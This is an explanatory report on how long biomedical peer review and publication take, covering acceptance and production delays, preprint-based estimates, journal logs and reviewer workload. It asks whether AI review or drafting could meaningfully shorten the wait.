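# Publication delay and AI-driven research: how long peer review takes in biomedicine and whether AI can shorten it

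## How a biomedical paper gets published, and where AI is expected to help

Biomedical researchers publish their results mainly in scientific journals. Before accepting a paper, a journal's editor usually sends it for peer review, in which two or three outside experts in the field criticise it and advise the editor whether to publish it. The whole process commonly takes months, although each expert spends only hours reading and writing. Large language models, systems trained to predict and produce text, can now do much of that reading and writing, and several leaders of AI companies expect AI to speed up biology enormously. Whether AI can also shorten the wait between a finished manuscript and a published paper depends on what causes the delay.

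Publication delay can be measured in three ways. *Acceptance delay* is the number of days from a journal's recorded receipt of a manuscript to its acceptance, including the time the authors spend on revisions. *Production delay* runs from acceptance to the article's first appearance online. *Total latency* runs from the day the manuscript is ready for submission to its publication in any journal, so it includes time spent on submissions that were rejected. Many journals print their dates beside each article, which makes the first two delays easy to calculate. Total latency is harder to establish because an article shows only the dates from the journal that published it, even if other journals rejected it first.

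### One manuscript, two journals

Suppose a university laboratory has found that a common blood-pressure drug slows scarring in the kidneys of mice. A postdoctoral researcher drafts the paper, the co-authors correct it, and the group agrees on a final text. Christie, White and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing publication delay to improve the efficiency and impact of conservation science*, call the time from the end of data collection to the first submission "write-up delay". None of the three clocks includes this delay. Drafting is probably the task that a language model shortens most directly, but any weeks it saves there fall before total latency begins.

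The authors then choose a single journal, because the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which publishes recommendations for medical journals, tells authors not to submit the same manuscript to several at once. ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications* explains that two journals might both claim the right to publish the paper, and both might do the work of reviewing it. Authors who try a prestigious journal first therefore risk having to start again at another. On the day they submit, they can also post the manuscript online as a preprint, a public version that no journal has reviewed. Readers then have the findings at once, but the wait for journal publication continues.

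At the first journal, staff check the format, and an editor then reads the manuscript for suitability. Drozdz and Ladomery (2024), in *The Peer Review Process*, describe these as separate steps. An editor who finds the paper unsuitable or too weak can reject it without outside review, which is a desk rejection. Researchers rarely get to see the records of this stage. Hartstein and Blümel (2021), in *Editors between Support and Control by the Digital Infrastructure*, obtained one set, the log of the manuscript-handling software at four journals of a single biomedical publisher. It covers 14,392 manuscripts from 2011 and 2015 and 278,098 time-stamped events. Among those events are 13,973 completed editorial decisions but only 3,222 completed reviews, which suggests that editors settled most manuscripts by themselves. (This publisher employs full-time editors who share an office, so work there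 may pass from hand to hand more smoothly than at a journal whose editors are also working scientists.)

Once the kidney paper passes desk review, the editor has to find reviewers, usually at least two. Experts decline because of a conflict of interest, a gap in their knowledge or a lack of time, and an editor with too few acceptances has to invite others. Hartstein and Blümel's log records 19,878 contacts between editors and potential referees, 8,937 acceptances and 7,743 refusals. Those who accept, almost all of them unpaid, receive the manuscript in confidence and write a report, usually free text with a list of major and minor points. They comment on the design, data, novelty and writing, and may ask for further experiments.

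After the reviewers submit their reports, which are only advisory, the editor makes the first decision to accept the paper, reject it or ask for revisions. Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the editor is ultimately responsible for everything in the journal, and the journal may disregard any recommendation. The patent for the software behind Hartstein and Blümel's log provides for an automatic decision to publish, based on a ranking of the reviewers' verdicts. Hartstein and Blümel found no sign that the publisher used such a feature, and editors made the final decisions themselves.

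If one reviewer likes the kidney paper but the other finds the advance too small for this journal, the editor may reject it. Rejection is common. The log contains 9,835 rejections, 1,711 acceptances and 2,433 requests for revision. ICMJE urges editors to reject unwanted manuscripts as soon as possible so that the authors can submit elsewhere, but Hartstein and Blümel found that bad news took longer to send, apparently because editors drafted those letters with care.

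So the authors choose a second journal, reformat the text and submit it to a new editor, who will look for new reviewers. Christie and colleagues define "resubmission delay" as the time from the first submission to the submission to the journal that publishes the paper. They also list schemes that would let several journals use one set of reviews. One of these, Peerage of Science, attracted too little support from journals and authors, and its founders abandoned it.

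At the second journal both reviewers see merit in the paper. One of them asks whether the drug protects the kidney directly or only by lowering blood pressure, and wants the experiment repeated with a new group of mice to find out. The editor requests a major revision. The authors run the experiment, rewrite the results and return the manuscript with a rebuttal letter that answers each comment. All of this time counts towards acceptance delay, even though nobody at the journal has anything to do while the authors work. After a major revision the editor often sends the paper back to the reviewers for a second round. Drozdz and Ladomery know of no general limit on the number of rounds, and some manuscripts in Hartstein and Blümel's log reached a sixth version. The editor accepts the kidney paper after two rounds. The publisher's staff then copy-edit and typeset the article, the authors correct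 the proofs, and the article appears online.

### What peer review is for

People expect peer review to find errors, improve papers, sort them, and give readers a reason to trust them, but these expectations arose at different times. Drozdz and Ladomery trace peer review before publication to 1731, when the editor of *Medical Essays and Observations* began sending articles to knowledgeable readers only to help select them. In 1893 the editor of the *British Medical Journal* became the first to have outside experts analyse manuscripts in depth, and the aims of reducing errors and improving content came with that later practice.

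Modern accounts of the purpose of peer review still differ in emphasis. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, a study from psychology, puts validity first and improvement second, and separates judging a paper's originality and significance from judging its fit with the journal. ICMJE concedes that the value of peer review is widely debated, but says that it gives a manuscript a fair hearing, helps editors choose and often improves the reporting. Readers may have other priorities. *Do peer review models affect clinicians' trust in journals?* surveyed 178 junior doctors, most without formal training in reviewing. Asked to rate each purpose, 52% gave the top rating to checking that the research was sound, 46% to checking the interpretation of the data, and only 9% to helping the editor decide.

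Stephen (2022), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, found that reviewers' criticism had a limited effect on the final content of accepted papers. The article *Peer review* acknowledges that improvements in quality are hard to document but defends the practice as a norm that underpins the integrity of research. It cites a project in which about 4,000 academic researchers across disciplines named peer review as the most important factor in whether scientific information is trustworthy.

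One step need not serve all four purposes. Staff can screen for plagiarism before any expert sees the manuscript. Some journals want an independent statistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper. Editors already do much of the sorting at the desk, and readers can criticise a paper after it appears. Trust is harder to separate, because readers must believe that competent outsiders examined the work and that somebody is accountable for the verdict. An *AI review*, in which a large language model assesses a manuscript, might therefore find errors well but do little for trust. In January, ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI with a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which holds humans responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helps to write and tells authors not to list AI as an author. Reviewers must ask the journal's permission before using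 AI on a review, and confidentiality may forbid them to upload the manuscript.

### Four kinds of time

The months between the kidney paper's first submission and its publication fall into four kinds of time. *Cognitive work* is reading, checking, criticising, writing and judging, and is best measured in hours of effort. *Coordination delay* is time the manuscript spends waiting for the right people to come forward, reply, agree or take responsibility. *Physical work* is the new experiments that reviewers request in revision. *Queueing* is waiting for staff or production when everyone concerned has agreed and the only obstacle is limited capacity.

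Dates alone do not separate the four. A reviewer who returns a report after three weeks may have spent one afternoon on it, with the rest being coordination delay, but an editorial log contains only the two time stamps. The names of logged events help a little. The software in Hartstein and Blümel's study recorded 14,261 waits for an editor to be assigned and 12,976 for potential referees to be assigned, but these counts don't show how long the waits lasted.

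The fictitious calendar below shows which clock is running at each stage and which kind of time probably takes up most of that stage. Total latency runs from 3 February to the end of the calendar.

| Dates | Stage | Who acts | Journal clock | Main kind of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 3 February | Writing up | Authors | None | Cognitive work |
| 3 February – 14 April | First journal: check, review, rejection | Editor, reviewers | None that the published article shows | Coordination delay |
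| 14 April – 5 May | Choosing a second journal, reformatting | Authors | None | Cognitive work, coordination delay |
| 5 – 12 May | Editorial check | Staff, editor | Acceptance delay | Queueing |
| 12 May – 9 June | Search for reviewers | Editor | Acceptance delay | Coordination delay |
| 9 June – 14 July | Reports and first decision | Reviewers, editor | Acceptance delay | Coordination delay, some cognitive work |
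| 14 July – 13 October | Revision with a new mouse experiment | Authors | Acceptance delay | Physical work |
| 13 October – 10 November | Second round and acceptance | Reviewers, editor | Acceptance delay | Coordination delay |
| 10 November – 8 December | Copy-editing, typesetting, proofs | Publisher's staff, authors | Production delay | Queueing |

The published article would show an acceptance delay of 189 days and a production delay of 28. Total latency is 308 days, because the paper also spent 91 days at the first journal and moving to the second.

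### The prediction that AI will compress biology

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Small numbers of skilled people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, and many of the discoveries do not depend on one another. He therefore thinks more talent working in parallel could raise the rate at least tenfold.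 He expects the AI to design experiments and direct the people or robots who carry them out, as well as analyse data.

Amodei also identifies limits. Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, many experiments have to follow one another, and communicating with people takes time. He is therefore very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. The essay's list of limiting factors does not name journals, though peer review involves communicating with people. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time. He has since repeated the forecast. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported it in September, and Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, described a November video in which Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than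 a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timetable impossible, and several doctors also objected.

AI already does some research tasks much faster than people can. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Early users of Kosmos, a later FutureHouse system, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. Anthropic says its work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes, and a language model can review a complete manuscript in minutes or hours.

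Blekhman and others suspect that the publication process may move only as fast as its slowest step. If a manuscript spends most of its time waiting for reviewers, editors or mouse experiments, using AI to draft and review it faster may bring publication forward very little.

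## Publication dates: how long papers take

Most of what researchers know about publication delay comes from calculating the time between recorded dates. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, has fields for the days on which a journal received a manuscript, accepted it and put it online. Publishers can leave these fields blank. Researchers can download the records and calculate the acceptance and production delays of millions of articles. They discard impossible results, such as an acceptance dated before receipt. The kidney paper described earlier would have an acceptance delay of 189 days and a production delay of 28 days.

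A few papers take years, which pulls the mean upwards, so most studies report the median, the value that half of the papers exceed. *When will I get my paper back?* (Maggio, Bynum and colleagues, 2020) covers 4,735 articles on the education of health professionals. Their mean time from acceptance to appearance in PubMed was 83 days, but the median was 23.

### About a hundred days to acceptance

In the mid-2010s many scientists believed that publication was getting slower. Powell (2016) asked whether they were right in *The waiting game*, a feature for *Nature*. To find out, Himmelstein, in *The history of publishing delays*, calculated the acceptance delay of 3,330,333 articles from 1965 to 2015 and the production delay of 2,765,750 articles from 1997 to 2015.

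Only a few journals deposited dates before 1981. From then on, the median acceptance delay stayed near 100 days, and very long delays became rarer. Production delay fell by about half after the early 2000s, as journals moved online, and the median stayed around 25 days from 2009. Production got faster at 69% of journals, but about as many journals became slower to accept papers as became faster.

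Production is therefore a small target for AI. If software copy-edited and typeset every article instantly, the typical paper would appear less than four weeks sooner, and at some journals the gain would be smaller still. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) covers papers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Among 295 manuscripts that journals had accepted since July 2025, publication followed acceptance by a median of 9 days. (This is a narrow sample of manuscripts on their way to a free public archive. The median manuscript reached the archive's submission system only 72 days after acceptance, so readers without a subscription could wait much longer than the publication date suggests.)

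Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres (2026) conducted the largest study of acceptance delay, *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*. They started with all 36.6 million articles in PubMed's 2024 release and kept those with received and accepted dates at least one day apart. Within each journal, they kept only the most common type of article, because letters and editorials often skip the usual review. This left 7,758,839 articles in 8,860 journals. The median delays for the groups of authors they compared were between 90 and 118 days, close to Himmelstein's figure, and did not change substantially between 2003 and 2024.

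Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues mainly asked whether women wait longer. Papers with a female first author took a median of 101 days, against 94 for those with a male first author. The gap was wider when the first and corresponding authors were the same gender, at 118 days for women and 103 for men. (The corresponding author deals with the journal, and in biomedicine is often the head of the laboratory.) Women's papers were slower in about 70% of journals, although a few fields, including genetics and molecular biology, showed the reverse for first authors. The team then ran a regression on 600,000 articles that controlled for journal, year, length, number of authors, readability and national income. A male first author was associated with about 3 fewer days, and a male corresponding author with about 4 fewer. So a good part of the raw gap comes from differences in the papers and where their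 authors send them, and a smaller part remains unexplained.

The country gap is larger. Papers whose first author worked in a low-income country took a median of 122 days, against 97 for the rest, and the median was 140 days when the corresponding author worked in one. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues suggest that reviewers may hold these authors to a higher standard, or that the authors may have less money for the extra experiments reviewers request or face a language barrier. For the gender gap, they consider prejudice among editors and reviewers, and slower revision by authors with heavier duties at home or in teaching. With only two dates per paper, we can't tell which of these explanations are correct.

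The flat trend needs two qualifications. First, PubMed's 2024 release contains articles indexed up to the end of 2023, so the series effectively stops about a year after language models came into wide use and can't show whether AI has made any difference since. Second, an average over millions of papers can stay level while many journals slow down. Suppose 900 papers a year wait 120 days at ordinary journals and 100 wait 36 days at a very fast publisher. The mean is 112 days. If the ordinary journals then slow to 135 days while the fast publisher triples its output, the mean is 110 days.

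Journalology's *Speed and workloads* reports a 2022 analysis by the publishing analyst Christos Petrou, in which the mean time from submission to publication fell from 199 days in 2011–12 to 163 in 2019–20. Much of the improvement came from two publishers, the American Chemical Society and MDPI, an open-access publisher that grew enormously over those years and in 2020 accepted papers in 36 days. But the mix of journals probably doesn't fully explain the flat trend, because the regression by Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues controlled for journal and still found almost no change from year to year.

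Well-known journals seem to have slowed. Manusights' *Peer Review Timelines by Journal* (2026) compares 65 journals in 2014–15 and 2024–25, and the median journal's acceptance delay grew by 32.5%. The result depends heavily on which journals are included. All ten Cell Press journals became slower, all five MDPI journals became faster, and without the Cell Press titles the median increase is 13.8%. Manusights sells manuscript review to authors and chose the journals itself, most of them prominent, so the figure can't be generalized to biomedicine as a whole.

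### From first version to publication: about two hundred days

Acceptance delay describes one journal's handling of a paper. Preprints can be used to estimate total latency, because servers such as bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for medicine record when the authors posted the first version, and software can match each preprint to the resulting journal article. For 129,769 preprints on the two servers that were later published in 4,459 journals, the median time from first version to publication was 199 days. The median for each field ranged from 139 days for infectious diseases, where pandemic papers shortened the wait, to 238 days for radiology and imaging.

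This is about twice Himmelstein's figure, and the kidney paper shows how both can be right. PubMed would show only the 189 days at the second journal as the acceptance delay. If the authors had posted a preprint the day they first submitted the paper, a researcher who linked it to the published article would count all 308 days, including production and the 91 days spent on the first journal and the move to the second.

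Journals can also shorten the recorded delay by treating a revised paper as a new submission. If the second journal had rejected the paper in July and invited the authors to resubmit it after doing the mouse experiment, instead of requesting a major revision, it could have recorded the resubmission date, 13 October, as the date of receipt. The acceptance delay would have dropped from 189 days to 28, although the actual wait would have been the same. Himmelstein points to evidence that journals favour "reject and resubmit" over "revise" in order to report shorter delays. PubMed has no standard for the received date either, and some journals enter the day a revised version came in. Himmelstein therefore thinks that PubMed's dates probably understate how long acceptance takes.

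How much each of these mechanisms adds is uncertain. Production accounts for perhaps 25 of the extra 100 days, although medians do not add up exactly. Rejections may delay the typical paper less than authors' complaints suggest. Wallach, Egilman and colleagues (2018), in *Biomedical journal speed and efficiency*, asked corresponding authors about the publication history of a recent clinical study, starting with its first submission to any journal. The median number of submissions was one, so at least half of the papers were accepted by the first journal they were sent to. Even so, the 212 authors who could supply dates reported a median of 5 months to acceptance and 7 months to publication. Seven months is close to the 199 days found using preprint servers, which is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. However, only 21% of the authors answered, and they relied on memory.

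The gap is probably also due to differences between the samples. Millions of PubMed articles come from quick, unselective journals, whereas authors who post preprints may aim more often for selective ones, where papers take longer.

The starting date is also inexact, because authors don't always post a preprint on the day the manuscript is ready for submission. According to *PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025), earlier studies of bioRxiv found that many preprints are posted too late for readers' comments to have much effect. A preprint posted halfway through review makes the delay look shorter than it was, while one posted months before submission to get comments makes it look longer. The same studies found that about 30% of bioRxiv preprints never appear in a journal, so they have no end date and are left out of the calculation.

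Short follow-up also makes publication delays look shorter than they are. In *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, 161 of 329 medRxiv preprints reached a journal within 12 months, after a median of 5.3 months. Those on subjects other than COVID-19 took a median of 7.0 months. Both medians exclude papers that took more than a year, so they underestimate the delay for all preprints that will eventually reach a journal. Pandemic papers are an especially poor guide to other papers. In *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, only 7,712 of 39,243 preprints from 2020 and 2021 had a matching journal article.

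Among the linked preprints, the time to publication grew by four weeks between 2014 and 2019, while acceptance delay across PubMed stayed flat. Authors may have gone through more rejections before finding a journal. They may also have started posting earlier, or newer users of the servers may have worked in fields where publication is slower. Either of these could explain the increase without any change at the journals.

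### Differences between specialties and journals

Across 69 studies of accepted biomedical papers, the mean time from submission to publication ranged from 91 to 639 days. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how long papers took, and some arises because the studies used different end dates, such as the release of the print issue.

For general medicine, Maggio and colleagues cite figures from 781 articles in 18 journals of internal medicine and primary care. The median acceptance delay was 123 days and the median production delay was 68 days. Acceptance took longer in their own field, at 163 days. Skrzypczak, Skrzypczak and Skrzypczak (2022), in *Publication Times and Impact Factors (IFs) in Dentistry Journals*, took five articles from each of 89 dental journals and found a median of 115 days to acceptance. Online publication followed 17 days after acceptance and the print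 issue 153 days after acceptance, so the total delay to print was more than twice the delay to online publication.

In *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy*, Phillips and Horn (2025) used the times that journals advertise on their own websites. The median time to a final decision after peer review was 198 days among the 25 health-policy journals that gave one. Journals more often reported how long they took to make a first decision without review. Phillips and Horn suspect that journals prefer to advertise the steps they control.

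The most recent figures come from two collections of journals. *Hold On Hope*, an April 2026 analysis of 2025 PubMed dates, covered 17 journals of cell biology and general science and found median acceptance delays from 41 days at *Cells*, an MDPI journal, to 327 days at *Nature Cell Biology*. In the Manusights collection of 104 journals, the median of the journal medians was 153 days, and the middle half of journals fell between 99 and 221 days. The median was 30 days at *Nutrients*, another MDPI journal, and 423.5 days at *Nature Neuroscience*.

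| Sample | Size | Median acceptance delay (days) | Median production delay (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General medicine and primary care, 2016 | 781 articles, 18 journals | 123 | 68 (online or print, whichever came first) |
| Education of health professionals, 2008–2018 (Maggio and colleagues) | 4,735 articles, 8 journals | 163 | 23 (to appearance in PubMed) |
| Dentistry, 2020 (Skrzypczak and colleagues) | 5 articles from each of 89 journals | 115 | 17 |
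| Health policy, journals' own figures, 2024 (Phillips and Horn) | 25 or 26 of 57 journals | 198 (to final decision) | 25.5 |
| Cell biology and general science, 2025 (*Hold On Hope*) | 17 journals | 41 to 327, by journal | 6 to 48, by journal |
| Selected journals, 2024–2025 (Manusights) | 104 journals | 153 (median of journal medians) | Not given |

Publication times vary widely even within one journal. At *Nature Communications*, the middle half of the Manusights sample took between 179 and 320 days, and *Hold On Hope* includes a paper there that took 3,263 days, almost nine years, from submission to publication. An earlier comparison across many disciplines found that differences between articles in the same journal explained most of the variation in time to acceptance, whereas production delay depended mostly on the journal. This makes sense if typesetting is routine and review time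 depends on which reviewers are available and what they ask for.

The measurements also depend on which items are counted as articles. Some publishers label previews and short commentaries as journal articles, and these often go from receipt to acceptance in days. When Manusights excluded them, its overall median rose from 147 to 153 days. The median for *Kidney International* rose from 135.5 to 211 days, although Manusights had also drawn a new sample of papers, which may account for some of the change.

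### Three changes of speed

In 2025 Petrou, who had worked for the publisher Springer Nature, examined two journals and a publisher whose publication times had changed sharply. His figures are averages, so they are somewhat higher than medians would be.

*PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that covers all of science, took 157 days to accept a paper in 2020 and another 26 to publish it. Acceptance delay rose to 181 days by the end of 2021, peaked at 221 in January 2023, and fell back to about 180 by the end of that year. But production delay rose from just over 30 days for most of 2022 to more than 50 at the end of 2023 and more than 60 in early 2025, so the total barely improved. Papers have taken about 235 days in the three years to 2025, up from 183 for most of 2019 and 2020.

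Petrou also estimated how many papers were waiting at each stage, counting only those the journal eventually accepted. The number in review grew from about 6,500 in early 2020 to about 9,000 in late 2021. Assuming a steady queue, dividing these numbers by the average review time gives about 41 of these papers entering review each day at the start and 50 at the end. The journal was therefore handling about a fifth more papers and taking about 15% longer over each. Later the production queue more than doubled, to nearly 3,000. Petrou thinks a surge of submissions early in the pandemic overloaded the reviewing stage, and the papers then moved on to a production stage that could not keep up. He inferred this from dates, without access to the journal's internal records, but it fits the order of events.

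A tool that sped up review at *PLOS ONE* in 2023 would have sent papers sooner to a production department that was already behind, and the papers would have spent some of the time saved waiting there.

Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, ran many special issues, collections on one theme that guest editors organise. Until 2019 it accepted papers for them about a week faster than ordinary papers, which is normal for invited work. The gap grew to 38 days by the second quarter of 2020 and 56 days in 2022, when special-issue papers took 67 days and ordinary papers 123. Special-issue papers sped up because paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless manuscripts for paying authors, had targeted the special issues. Mass retractions followed, the citation index Web of Science dropped several of the journals, and Wiley gave up the Hindawi name. Petrou points out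 that the gap was already wide two years before anyone inside the company raised concerns.

*Frontiers in Oncology* then slowed down. It accepted papers in 77 days in July 2022, in 103 days a year later, after news of the Hindawi retractions had spread, and in almost 120 days by late 2024. Paper mills have also targeted oncology, and Petrou thinks the publisher may have added checks. The journal's output fell from about 7,650 papers in 2022 to 3,700 in 2024, which makes this more plausible. At *PLOS ONE*, by contrast, the delay grew as papers piled up. A loss of staff or a rise in submissions that the journal went on to reject could produce the same pattern, but closer scrutiny is the simpler explanation.

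A short delay is therefore not a merit in itself, and it doesn't prove that a journal is careless. It may come from an editorial office that answers messages promptly or from reviewers who barely read the paper, and the dates can't distinguish the two. MDPI's journals are uniformly fast, which critics take as a warning sign, but some commenters on Petrou's article objected that eight weeks of review need not be worse than ten. The useful comparison at Hindawi was between two kinds of paper it published. In dentistry, Skrzypczak and colleagues found no correlation between a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, and the time it took to accept papers.

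Petrou still thinks papers sit in inboxes for far too long. He wants submission checks to take minutes and reviews to take hours. Any use of AI to shorten publication should be judged by whether it cuts that idle time without also cutting the scrutiny that *Frontiers in Oncology* seems to have added.

### What the dates leave out

Only published papers have publication dates. *Journal response time* (Joubert, 2026) describes a short manuscript that had been with the *Pan African Medical Journal* for 22 months without a first decision. PubMed's figures will include those 22 months only if that journal eventually accepts the manuscript. If it rejects the manuscript and another journal publishes it, the record will not include them. In an earlier study of the same journal, Joubert and colleagues found that the median time to a first response for rejected papers was 15 days, but one response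 took 381 days.

Publishers also decide whether to deposit dates at all. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues could use only about a fifth of PubMed's articles, partly because some publishers deposit no dates. Maggio and colleagues had dates for only 25% of the articles in their field, and *Academic Medicine*, which publishes the most articles in that field, supplied none. In dentistry, 38% of journals gave no time to acceptance. The missing journals are probably not a random sample, since the dental journals that published these dates had higher impact factors.

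Some of the recorded dates are wrong. One paper in the *Hold On Hope* dataset has a submission date of 1 January 1970, more than 40 years before its journal began. Errors this large are easy to remove. Smaller ones are harder to notice, such as a date that is a few weeks late because the journal started counting after an initial quality check instead of at submission.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reports that 545 journal articles evaluating language models took a median of 137 days from receipt to publication. The models were already a median of 299 days old when the journals received the articles. Above all, the dates don't show how long editors, reviewers, authors and the publisher's staff each had the manuscript.

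## Journal records and reviewer surveys: where the time goes and who reviews

An editor can use a journal's manuscript log to work out who had a manuscript on any given day. Few journals publish such analyses, and large publishers tend to treat the logs as trade secrets. The clearest account comes from a physics journal. For medicine, the best substitute is a survey in which authors reported how long each stage took.

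### Editors, reviewers and authors

*Peer-review at Quantum* (Gogolin, 2018) analysed 92 manuscripts that had reached a final outcome at *Quantum*, a physics journal whose editors are volunteers with full-time research jobs. The 49 accepted papers took a median of 138 days from submission to acceptance, over an average of 2.2 rounds of review. They spent a median of 86 days with reviewers, 40 with the authors and 14 with the editors.

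These figures depend on what counts as time with reviewers. Gogolin counts a reviewer as active from the day the editor sends the invitation until the reviewer declines, submits a report, or has been silent for 30 days. Every day with at least one active reviewer counts, so the 86 days include time spent waiting for replies to invitations, including some that were never answered. The editors sent 661 invitations to get 325 reports, and the median report arrived 29 days after its invitation.

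The median time with the editors was 14 days, but of 163 manuscripts (apparently including some still under review), 17 spent more than 40 days with them. Gogolin looked into these 17 and held the editors partly responsible for at least 11. Some editors had invited too few reviewers at the start or been slow to replace those who declined. Sometimes the journal had taken too long to find an editor for the manuscript. One paper needed 13 invitations and spent 99 days with the editors and 103 with reviewers. The journal then hired two assistants to watch for manuscripts that nobody was working on.

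The second set of records is closer to biomedicine. *Review times in peer review* (Mrowinski, Fronczak and colleagues, 2015) covers 323 invitations that one editor sent for 58 manuscripts in the biochemistry and biotechnology section of the *Journal of the Serbian Chemical Society*. The editor usually invited five people at once, one of them a personal acquaintance. The editor sent a reminder to anyone who hadn't answered within about 7 days, and gave up after another 10 days. Among the people the editor did not know, 51% never answered, so each of them could hold up the search for about 17 days.

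Acquaintances who completed a review took 23 days on average from invitation to report, and strangers took 20. But 89% of acquaintances completed a review, compared with 31% of strangers. Mrowinski and colleagues used these rates to simulate an editor who sends a new batch of invitations whenever the last one yields too few reports. Getting two reviews took an average of 32 days when the editor invited two acquaintances at a time, and 70 days with two strangers. Inviting seven strangers at a time cut the wait to 29 days, but this will often produce more reviews than the paper needs.

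After the reviews came in, the authors took an average of 34 days to revise, and the editor's final decision followed 8 days later. These 42 days were longer than the time spent collecting reviews, so the authors had the manuscript for more than 40% of the process.

*Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017) uses 3,500 reports posted between 2013 and 2016 on SciRev, a website where researchers describe their experience with journals. Medical journals, the subject of 640 reports, took an average of 8 weeks to send a first decision. The papers they accepted spent 12 weeks with the journal in total, and authors spent 38 days on the first revision. SciRev does not separate editors' time from reviewers' time, and the people who post there are not a representative sample. Across all fields, researchers whose papers were rejected reported waiting four weeks longer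 for a first response than those whose papers were accepted, which may partly reflect who chooses to post.

| Accepted papers | Days with editors | Days with reviewers | Editors and reviewers together | Days with authors | Authors' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Quantum* (medians) | 14 | 86 | about 100 | 40 | 29% |
| SciRev, medicine (means) | – | – | 84 | 38 | 31% |
| SciRev, public health (means) | – | – | 91 | 29 | 24% |
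| SciRev, all fields (means) | – | – | 119 | 39 | 25% |

The SciRev shares are probably slightly low because they count only the first revision. Even so, the journal had the manuscript for roughly 70% of the time in both physics and medicine. The kidney paper, with its new mouse experiment, spent nearly half of its acceptance delay with the authors, but that is probably not typical of medicine. In the SciRev data, 60% of medical authors returned their first revision within a month, which is too short for most new animal experiments, so their revisions were probably mostly rewriting and reanalysis. A language model can help with both. At selective laboratory journals, physical work probably takes up more of the delay.

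Huisman and Smits think editors cause more delay than people assume. They point to desk rejections, which need no reviewer but took an average of 10 days in medicine and 12 days across all fields. Across all fields, 17% took more than four weeks, although the abstract alone would often have been enough to decide. Journals with higher impact factors also responded faster, which Huisman and Smits attribute partly to better-organised offices. They acknowledge that reviewers may also work faster for a prestigious journal, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the delay comes from editors.

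*When peer review drags on* (Felisi, Vecchio and Odone, 2026) describes an extreme case. In August 2024, Felisi, a medical resident in Italy, submitted a first manuscript, on cervical cancer screening in northern Uganda. After 380 days the journal had still not assigned it to an editor, although Felisi checked the website weekly and sent regular reminders. Faster reviewing, by people or by AI, would have made no difference because the manuscript never reached a reviewer.

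The SciRev reports are about ten years old, and more recent figures are hard to find, but the psychology journal Cyberpsychology publishes its own. Its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* gives a median of 117 days from submission to the first decision with reviews, down from 153 in 2024. The 2025 mean was 139 days, compared with about 98 for psychology in SciRev, but a single journal can't show whether the field has slowed.

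### Six hours of work

All the figures for how long a review takes come from reviewers' own estimates. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) cites three surveys that found a mean of 8.5 hours in 2008, a mean of 6 hours in 2009 and a median of 5 hours in 2016. It uses 6 hours, partly because people tend to overestimate how much they work. *The political economy of academic publishing* reports an estimate of 7.35 hours from Austrian social scientists. Second-round reviews probably take less time than first-round ones.

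The median report at *Quantum* arrived 29 days after the invitation. That is about 21 working days, or 166 working hours, so a six-hour review takes up less than 4% of that time.

In medicine, an accepted paper spends 12 weeks with the journal, or 480 working hours. SciRev authors in medicine received an average of 2.2 reports and went through 2.05 rounds. If each reviewer spent six hours on each round and they worked one after another, the reviewing would take 27 hours, or 6% of the 480. Because reviewers work at the same time, it would take only about 12 hours on the calendar, or 2.5%. Editors also read and think, but no survey here measures their hours.

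A tool that made each reviewer twice as fast would therefore save less than one working day of the 12 weeks. It might save more indirectly, because a reviewer can fit a three-hour task into an afternoon but may have to wait for a free day to do a six-hour one. That seems plausible, but the records don't include a test of it.

Deadlines seem to affect how long reviewers take more than the hours of work a review requires. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* (Midway, Hendee and Daugherty, 2024) found that reviewers usually took about 19 to 21 days after agreeing to review, at journals that ask for reports within 21 days and send reminders. In *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers* (Zupanc, 2023), a study of the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A*, about two-thirds of reviewers submitted early, typically by 8 to 10 days, and one-third were late.

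An editor who needs two reports has to wait for the slower one. If each reviewer independently has a one-in-three chance of being late, at least one will be late for five papers in nine. Replacing one human review with an AI review would reduce the chance of a late report to one in three, and only replacing both would reduce it to zero.

### How much reviewing gets done, and by whom

*Reviewer capacity* is the number of competent reviews that willing experts can supply in a given period. Nobody counts it directly, so researchers estimate the demand for reviews and ask who could meet it.

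Aczel and colleagues estimated that peer review took about 131 million hours worldwide in 2020. They assumed three reviews for each of the 4.7 million articles the Dimensions database lists for that year, two in the first round and one in the second. They also assumed two reviews for each of the 3.8 million manuscripts that journals rejected after review. The total is 21.8 million reviews, at six hours each. They valued the time of reviewers in the United States alone at 1.5 billion dollars.

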